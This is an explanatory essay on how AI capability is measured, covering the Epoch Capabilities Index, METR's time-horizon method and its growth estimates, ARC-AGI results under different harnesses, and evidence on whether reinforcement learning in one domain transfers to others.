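A benchmark score measures the number of correct answers, but ability isn't proportional to that number. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. A score of zero seldom means complete inability, and progress can appear to stop near 100% only because the test has no harder questions. The value of a higher score also depends on the use. An autopilot that is right 99% of the time is about as useless as one that is right 90% of the time, whereas a system that made scientific breakthroughs on even 1% of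 its attempts could be transformative.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that a model's score on each benchmark rises with its capability along a logistic curve. Lewis points out that the choice of curve, which statisticians call the link function, determines how far apart models are in capability. Suppose successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, each model is about one unit of capability above the last, so progress is steady. If scores instead rise in a straight line with capability until they reach the ceiling, capability gains are proportional to the score gains of 23, 15 and 7 points, so progress is slowing.

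The two curves fit the data almost equally well. When Ho and colleagues tried both in the paper behind the index, one explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the other 86.8%. The choice matters less in practice than in the example, because a model near the ceiling of one benchmark is usually in the middle range of a harder one. Lewis accepts that a different link function would mostly change the gaps between neighbouring models and leave the broad trend unchanged.

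He puts more weight on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. If each benchmark could have its own shape, you could stretch any part of the capability scale, redraw the curves to match, and fit the scores exactly as well. The scores would then determine only the order of the models. IQ has a similar problem, because traditional tests rank people and then spread the ranks along a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition.

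Benchmarks also change along with the models. Lewis illustrates the problem this can cause with an obviously bad measure, a model's rank among all models so far. If a company releases one greatly improved model, the top rank rises by one. If it releases a hundred slightly different versions on the way to that model, the top rank rises by a hundred, though the final model is no better. The ECI could have a milder form of this problem, because people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time.

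Lewis suggests that this may explain some of the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024. Reasoning models and many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared at about that time. Tests that suit the new models would spread them further apart. In Lewis's analysis, benchmarks released from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as earlier ones. He calls the evidence far from conclusive, since the benchmarks may have become sharper and the statistical model may have accounted for that correctly.

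Loss has real units, and excess loss has a real zero. Lewis compares loss to reaction time, which tends to be shorter in people who score well on intelligence tests, although reacting twice as fast doesn't make someone twice as intelligent. Whether compute brings diminishing returns also depends on how the loss is expressed. Making Chinchilla and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss, and doing so again halves what is left, so the second increase brings about half the gain of the first. But the number of tokens that Barnett and Besiroglu's ideal judge needs goes from 9 to 19 to 37, so on this measure the second increase brings almost twice the gain of the first.

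### How METR constructs the time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Unlike ECI points, minutes have a true zero and an everyday meaning. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The version METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They ranged from single actions that take a few seconds to projects that take over 20 hours.

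METR first pays professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take. If several people succeed, it uses the geometric mean of their times, so that times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. If nobody has completed a task, researchers estimate its length. The model then tries each task several times, usually with a program checking the results. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model:

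p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task length, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted value of h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is one half because the difference of the logarithms is zero. The formula is nearly the same as the ECI's, except that METR gets each task's difficulty by timing people.

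The published results for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a horizon of about 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6. With these values, the formula gives a 50% chance of success on a 12-hour task, 80% on a 71-minute task, and 37% on a 30-hour task. These task lengths are the time people need, not the time the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

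Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded values for several models.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and without enough tasks that it fails, METR can't put a firm upper limit on its horizon. The original suite had few tasks even at shorter lengths; *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 between one and four hours.

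In March, METR (2026) tested how much the estimate depends on METR's own choices. Excluding publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves cut recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the human completion times also matter, because METR is likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest. A rough correction for this lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%.

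METR also edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and a steep curve would make such failures almost impossible, so the fitted curve is shallower. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so removing those failures shortens the estimated horizon.

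In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above that level were unreliable with its task suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse where success required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations designed by the models to be useful.

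### How fast the horizon grows

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a factor of 3.3 each year. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, a factor of 17 each year. METR later corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons more than those of older models. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, a factor of eight each year.

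The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but leaves the time between doublings unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, but every variation changed the doubling times by less than 10%. The doubling times could still be off by more than that if abler people attempted the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones. The available data don't show whether this happened.

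Lewis suspects that the speed-up after 2024 is also partly due to the mix of tasks in the suite. The easiest quarter of the tasks are mostly single software actions, and the trend steepens at about the point where models have mastered these and start to succeed at longer tasks. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look faster from there on. The ECI might have a similar bend where older benchmarks are replaced by newer ones, in which case the two measures wouldn't be independent evidence of acceleration.

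### A straight line and an exponential curve

Charts of the ECI show progress as a fairly straight line, while charts of time horizons in minutes curve steeply upward. Both can describe the same models. For example, if an index rises by 5 points every four months and every 5 points double the time horizon, then the index rises in a straight line while the horizon doubles every four months.

| Month | Index | Gain in index | Horizon (minutes) | Gain in horizon (minutes) |
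|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | – | 30 | – |
| 4 | 145 | 5 | 60 | 30 |
| 8 | 150 | 5 | 120 | 60 |
| 12 | 155 | 5 | 240 | 120 |
| 16 | 160 | 5 | 480 | 240 |

You can calculate either column from the other, so both contain the same information about the models. The real measures behave roughly like this, since the logarithm of the time horizon correlates well with the ECI. Lewis also finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to an increase of about six percentage points in the share of tasks a model completes on METR's test suite.

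He thinks the exponential comes from how people work, because the time a task takes someone rises exponentially as it gets harder for them. A child may need many times longer than an adult to work out 7 × 8, and the adult may need weeks with textbooks to answer a question that would take a doctoral student in mathematics an hour. Few people would conclude that the student has hundreds of times the adult's ability. The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than the professionals it hired on tasks that came from maintaining METR's code.

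If we measure capability in minutes, we reach the strange conclusion that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier progress in AI. METR's January table lists a time horizon of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, and its later estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 719, a gain of about 399 minutes. METR corrected its method between the two estimates, but this doesn't remove the problem, because Lewis, writing after the correction, gives Opus 4.5 only 293 minutes, which makes the gain larger. The wide confidence intervals don't remove it either, because whenever a quantity keeps doubling, the latest doubling adds as much as everything before it.

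Lewis finds only a loose link between minutes and economic value, while taking seriously the argument that minutes measure it because employers pay for labour by the hour. While horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of how much AI speeds up programmers gave results ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% gain.

Counting doublings gives more plausible results than counting minutes, but doublings may not be equal steps either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A series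 of models that improved at a constant rate would pass quickly through the first range and then seem to slow down.

### What doesn't depend on the scale

Many useful claims about AI progress don't require a scale with equal intervals. If one model is above another on the index in the table, it is also above it in minutes and on any other scale that preserves the order. Delays can also be compared without equal intervals. If a laboratory matched its rival's best model a year late in 2024 and six months late in 2026, its delay has halved on every such scale.

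Forecasts of when a model will be able to do a named task also don't depend on which column of the table one reads. In every column, models reach a 50% success rate on eight-hour tasks in month 16. A forecaster still has to decide which curve to extend. A straight line through the last two horizons before month 16 would predict a horizon of only 360 minutes for that month, instead of 480. Past data can help a forecaster choose. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line.

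METR's figure of a 1.9-fold speed-up for Anthropic depends more on how the index is scaled, because it compares gains at different points on the index. If a point near the top represented half as much improvement as a point lower down, the speed-up would disappear.

METR claims less for the time horizon than many people who cite it. Writing for METR (2026) in January, one of the original paper's main authors said the paper's most important results were the long-run doubling time and the date at which the trend reaches tasks of one working month. He added that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over to AI. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. They are similar for mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. The growth rate may differ too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports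 that between June and October the horizon for real research tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

Epoch AI presents the ECI as a way to compare models over periods too long for any one benchmark. That use requires little more than ranking the models. But Lewis says that Epoch AI goes further in its FAQ and treats the index as linear in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is. In an early version of the index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while many people had felt that the earlier step was larger. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made that step feel smaller, or that they had too little data on the older models. Lewis thinks the sizes of the steps come from the modelling assumptions and need not match anyone's impression.

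Some readers of Lewis's essay thought few specialists hold the view he attacks, and one commented that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. Another objected that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, which is one of Lewis's own points. Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary, because people care about money and jobs directly. But a trend can be unsafe to extend even when the measure is sound. A commenter who also liked revenue as a measure noted that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

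A more basic objection was that perhaps no scale is simply correct, even for temperature, and researchers should choose measurements that predict the outcomes they need. Thermometers based on different materials agree at the points where their makers calibrate them but can differ in between, and near absolute zero a single degree is far harder to remove than at room temperature. Temperature still has an advantage over capability, because the ratio of two temperatures in kelvins has a physical meaning that doesn't depend on any particular thermometer. That ratio alone determines the greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine. Lewis hopes the regularity of the scaling laws for loss may one day lead to a similar theory of capability. Until then, he recommends asking narrower questions, such as whether AI is increasing the number of successful cyberattacks.

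## Whether scale helps with unfamiliar kinds of task

Developers can't train a model on every task its users will bring, so its usefulness depends heavily on how much of what it learned in training carries over to new tasks. We can't tell from falling loss alone how much carries over, or whether more carries over in larger models.

### Low loss and distribution shift

Data are "in distribution" for a model if they come from the same sources as its training data, in the same proportions. Otherwise they are "out of distribution", and the difference from the training data is called a distribution shift.

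Suppose a model trains only on text about the years 1901 to 2099. Every fourth year in that period is a leap year, so the model could learn that simple rule. It could also learn the full rule, which excludes years divisible by 100 unless they are divisible by 400. Both rules give the same answer for every year in the text, including 2000, so they produce the same loss. They give different answers for 2100, which isn't a leap year. Neither more text about the same period nor a scaling law fitted to the loss would show which rule the model had learned.

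Because loss is an average, it can also hide failures on rare cases that the training text does cover. A model that is wrong about the year 2100 may have almost the same loss as one that is right, but the error matters a great deal if users ask mainly about that year.

Mild shifts from the training data, such as the shift from web pages to books in Kaplan and colleagues' tests, often do little harm. Larger shifts can matter a good deal. For example, Mayilvahanan and colleagues' models predicted general text about equally well but differed greatly on examination questions.

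### What counts as unfamiliar

To test a model on an unfamiliar task, researchers need to know what it was trained on, but leading developers keep their training data secret. Even having the data might not be enough. In his interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that it is very hard to understand how a model relies on its pretraining data, and that a model could make a mistake because the data happened to cover that point thinly.

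A task can also be partly familiar. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. The model could still have read a great deal about the original Slay the Spire, and much of what works in a game may also work in its sequel.

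One approach is to describe a new task by the familiar abilities it requires. The ADeLe Team rates each question on 18 scales, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences, and builds a profile of each model on the same scales. It then compares the two to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The team measures accuracy by how often the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. For 15 models, the scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions from tasks used to build the predictor, and from 0.73 to 0.85 on tasks left out of it. The small drop suggests that much of a model's performance on a new task can be predicted from abilities measured on other tasks. However, the models may already have been trained on these tasks, even though they were new to the predictor.

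### Scaling laws for transfer

Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured directly how much a model carries over to a different kind of data. They trained models on English text and then on Python code, and compared them with models of the same size trained only on Python. They asked how much extra Python the second kind of model would need to reach the same loss. This amount is the "effective data transferred", and when Python was scarce it followed a power law:

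D_T ∝ D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of Python the pretrained model was then trained on, and N is its number of parameters. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the transferred data by 10^0.38, or about 2.4. Using ten times more Python multiplies it by only about 1.5, so a tenfold increase in model size increases transfer about as much as a hundredfold increase in Python.

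This is good evidence that scale helps with a limited kind of transfer. The models trained on Python before they were tested on it, and English text from the web includes some discussion of programming. The study also measured loss on Python code, which doesn't show whether the models could write working programs. Pretraining on English helped little when Python was plentiful, and could even hold small models back.

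### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new situations differed from that experience. If two programs start with equal knowledge, for example, one that plays a board game well after ten games is more intelligent by this definition than one that needs ten million games to reach the same level.

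Chollet designed a set of puzzles to test this, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill in every enclosed shape" or "continue the pattern until it hits a wall". The test-taker has to work out the rule, which is different for every puzzle, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas that people acquire early in life, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

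ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but makes the rules harder to find. A puzzle may combine several rules or use a symbol whose meaning the test-taker must infer from the examples. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a player has to explore the game, build a model of how it works, figure out the goal, and plan how to reach it.

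| Benchmark | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020), about 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (a version of o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0% without reasoning, single digits with it (early 2025) | About 95% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.4% (GPT-5.5), 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Larger pretraining runs alone barely raised scores on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, language models improved greatly at most written tasks but gained only about five percentage points on these puzzles. Scores jumped with o3, a reasoning model that can use a lot of computation on each puzzle. It scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained the version tested on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, though the test puzzles were hidden. On ARC-AGI-2,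 the best models' scores rose from single-digit percentages in early 2025 to just over 50% by the end of the year.

### Two scores for the same model

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, one for each harness it was tested in. The test measures how many actions a model needs compared with people, so the score of 62.7% isn't the share of games it finished. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and it summarises long histories instead of cutting them off.

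In July, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing the harness, while the model produced a sixth as much output. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest part of the record of play once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and summarised the history, as its own products do.

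TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which many reports compared, came from different harnesses. Astra used an adapter, and Sol used the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far above Sol's score. The adapter made more difference than Astra's reasoning settings. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, well above its best result in the standard harness.

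It seems too harsh to treat the higher score as an artefact of the harness, as some people do, because the adapter provides memory but doesn't explain the games or suggest moves. People taking the test can also remember what they were thinking a minute earlier. ARC Prize has a reason to keep the standard harness, which lets it compare different companies' models under the same conditions. It also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to pass the test with that harness.

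### Skill at learning or practice at puzzles

One reading of these results is that models have become much better at acquiring new skills. The games behind Astra's scores were not public, so it couldn't have memorised their solutions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. In the adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models could solve the games.

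Astra's notes also look like the result of learning a game's rules. It wrote down objects, positions and plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. For example, it recorded an ordered series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. When another harness let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and then added programs for combat and moving guards.

On the other reading, developers trained their models for this kind of test. Models can't memorise hidden games, but developers can still write thousands of similar games for them to practise on. Sutskever told Patel that, from what he hears, every company has teams making new reinforcement learning environments, and he suspects that these teams often take ideas from the tests they want to do well on. Outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's score comes from such practice.

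The history of the series gives this suspicion some support. Reasoning models that did well on ARC-AGI-1 scored in single digits on ARC-AGI-2, although the format was the same and people could solve every puzzle. GPT-5.5 got 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 when leading models could already solve more than half of ARC-AGI-2. If high scores on one test had reflected a general ability to learn, we would expect models to have done better on the next. But each new test was designed to be harder for AI, and the harness held the models back on ARC-AGI-3, so the drops make the earlier gains look narrower than they were.

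A different objection is that the ARC tests may not measure anything useful. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' scores on the first two ARC tests with people's preferences between the models' answers and with results on practical tasks. Models that did better on ARC weren't reliably better on the other measures. Dhar and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop searching for intelligence and measure generality, meaning average performance over a wide range of tasks.

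That would give users more information about what a model can do for them, but it would lose the distinction Chollet wanted to draw. A model trained separately on every task in the range would count as fully general, even if it could not do a task just outside that range. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The ARC Prize games have fixed rules and definite goals, and real situations often have neither.

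### Whether reinforcement learning in one domain helps others

Controlled experiments avoid some of this uncertainty because researchers choose the extra training. Many recent experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Researchers then test whether practice in one domain, such as mathematics, improves performance in others.

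*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) first compared 18 published models that had gone through such training with their earlier versions on 16 benchmarks. On average, scores rose by 2.9 percentage points in the domains the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. Individual results varied widely outside the trained domains, where three models lost more than 20 points and one gained 24. Eight of the 18 got worse even in their own domain, so some of the losses elsewhere may come from poor training rather than from a failure to generalise.

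The team therefore ran its own experiment, training three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from one domain: mathematics, programming, or questions that need specialist knowledge. The mathematics model improved by 3.1 points on mathematics and also got better at programming, but it did worse on questions about law, medicine and finance. It lost 1.8 points across everything outside mathematics. The programming model also did worse on the knowledge questions. Oddly, the model trained on knowledge questions got worse at them and improved at mathematics.

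The choice of starting model also matters. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show this dependence more clearly in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, where they trained two larger models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems.

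| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3% | 33.1% | 25.9% | 28.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0% | 23.6% | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
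| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

Training on mathematics made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, and had the opposite effects on Gemma. Out of 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on 8 and Gemma on 4. One important difference is that Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, while Qwen had only been pretrained. Some of the changes may also reflect how a model presents its answers. Qwen's score on CoQA, the conversational reading test, rose from 11.8% to 53.6%, and it seems unlikely that training on mathematics improved its reading that much.

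Other experiments disagree about whether training in one domain helps even in neighbouring ones. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) finds that mathematics training helps with puzzles but often harms programming. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) finds almost no effect on programming or science questions, and that larger models got worse at a logic puzzle. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports more positive results. It calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy instead of a test score, and finds that training in one domain raised this minimum in another for nine of twelve pairs. Writing database queries benefited least from training in other domains.

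Results for agents are mixed too, though mostly positive. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), most agents did better in environments they hadn't trained in. But one model with 7 billion parameters saw its score on a simulated shopping site fall from 28.6 to 10.3 after it trained on BabyAI, a simulated world where an agent follows simple instructions. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that training agents on debugging and system tasks in only about 800 environments also improved their work in other domains. The tasks in those domains also involve typing commands into a computer, so useful habits could easily carry over.

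These results don't suggest that transfer reliably improves with size. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, larger models gained more in the domain they trained on, without a matching improvement in other domains. This is consistent with Hernandez and colleagues' law, which is based on their finding that larger models got more out of broad pretraining when they went on to learn Python. The experiments here test whether narrow practice helps with tasks that the model doesn't then practise. The models are also small by current standards (the largest in Hu and colleagues' comparison had 32 billion parameters), so the results may not hold for the leading systems.

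### What the extra training changes

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by supposing that a model first chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the model favour strategies that work on the training problems. On a new problem that resembles those, the model favours the same strategies, whether or not they suit it.

For example, suppose a model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. If A and B both work on the training problems and C doesn't, then in the limiting case of the theory, C disappears and the ratio of A to B stays the same, so the model uses A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. Its chance of choosing correctly rises from 30% to 37.5% on a new task where only B works, but falls from 20% to zero on one where only C works. Both changes happen without the model learning anything new about either task.

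Their experiments partly fit this account. In equal-sized samples of answers to 240 questions, the number of different approaches Qwen used per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. Mathematics training more than doubled its success on single attempts at AIME 2024. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved 83% of the problems, while the original solved 90%. On BoxNet, a puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training improved success on single attempts and raised success with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. This is also consistent with the theory, because training can make a rare but useful strategy more common.

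The results don't rule out new strategies. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in 16 answers from the original model. However, a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers, so this is weak evidence that training created any new strategies.

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what pretraining taught, it should help most with subjects that pretraining covered extensively. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) finds this pattern. Training in other domains improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining text. Performance on logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables improved mainly when the model trained on those tasks.

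*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) also supports this. Training on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Chat training seems unlikely to teach mathematics, so it probably made the model use knowledge it already had. Training on mathematics helped less with chat requests. Answers to open-ended requests improved only when a model did the scoring, and they improved more as the training requests became more open-ended.

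This also limits what a scaling law for reinforcement learning can predict. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training on mathematics, or on mathematics and programming, and extended them to nearly twice the compute. The predictions were reliable for mathematics, but less so for programming and planning. A developer may therefore be able to predict quite accurately how more training will affect the practised skill, but not how it will affect other skills.

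### Putting everything in the training data

Even if training in one domain does little for others, developers can still train models in more domains. Epoch AI quotes the writer Steve Newman, who asks how far one can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution". Epoch AI sees no limit in principle, as long as developers can afford the data and compute for each new task.

The finding that logic puzzles and tables need their own practice supports the view that each task needs its own data. Astra's success in hidden games is harder to reconcile with that view, unless the practice games were very similar. The agents that trained in two domains and improved in others also count against it. Together, the experiments suggest that training on one task helps with similar tasks, but nobody can say in advance how different a task can be and still benefit.

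Sutskever's claim that models generalise much worse than people is partly about the effects of this sort of practice. He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever told Patel that models are like the first student, only more so. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the gap between improvement in the practised domain and improvement elsewhere did widen as training went on, before levelling off.

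Sutskever also points out that people need much less data to learn. Someone who read 100,000 words a day for 15 years would read about 550 million words, and Chinchilla trained on roughly two thousand times as much text. He accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, and thinks this helps explain how teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people have a better way of learning.

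Astra's record on ARC-AGI-3, ten months after he said this, is the best evidence against his view. It learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the typical person who finished them. Whether that refutes him depends on what counts as experience. The test counts only actions within the game. It leaves out the text Astra read and any practice it had beforehand, as well as everything the human players had learned since birth, including from other games. Chollet's definition takes prior knowledge and experience into account, but no ARC score does so for a model whose training data are secret.

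## Agency as the ability to finish long tasks

"Agency" can mean two things. Agentic competence is the ability to complete tasks that take many dependent steps, such as moving a company's records to a new database without losing any. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour consistently serves some objective. A thermostat is goal-directed but has almost no competence, while a good builder is competent enough to build whatever a client orders. Scaling research deals mostly with competence, because researchers can count finished tasks. To assess goal-directedness, they would need to know whether an agent's failures are random or consistently serve some other objective.

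### Reliability per step

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with the same probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, the agent finishes with probability p^n. Half of its runs succeed when p^n = 0.5, which gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

When an agent's chance of getting each step right is close to 1, the length of task it can finish half the time, measured in steps, is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. Halving the error rate therefore doubles that length.

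| Success per step | Steps that half of runs survive | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that progress can look slower than it is. A model whose accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it can finish tasks ten times as long. If the number of steps a model can finish doubles regularly, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, its accuracy per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, a smaller gain each time.

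If the error rate per step fell in proportion to excess loss, this formula and a scaling law for loss would together predict much slower growth in task length than METR has measured. In the published Hoffmann fit, halving the excess loss takes about a hundred times the compute, so each doubling of task length would too. METR's estimates of the time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is about seven and a half doublings. On this assumption, they would have required some 10^15 times the compute, and no developer has increased compute by nearly that much. So either the mistakes that end tasks become rarer much faster than excess loss falls, or most of the improvement came from something other than better prediction of text. Both are plausible, because only a small share of tokens decides whether a step succeeds, and developers also changed how they train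 models after pretraining.

### Whether the failure rate is constant

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures them in minutes of human work, as METR does. He proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute. Each agent would then have a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon. An agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time, because it has to succeed on both days.

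Under the proposal, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, as METR originally found, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter rather than a third, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. His curves fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curves and needed one fewer constant, although he compared them only informally.

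METR's later curve for Opus 4.6 fits the proposal worse. The model's 80% horizon is 71 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, but a constant failure rate would make it nearly four hours. People also depart from the pattern. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would therefore predict 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the data may mix people of different ability.

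In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. He concluded that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their failure rates decline as a task goes on, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). Zhao argues that curves of success against task length can't support this conclusion because some tasks are harder per minute than others, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his original paper. For example, half of all tasks might be easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half might be hard, with a 50% chance.

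| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Average as a share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | – |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 76% |
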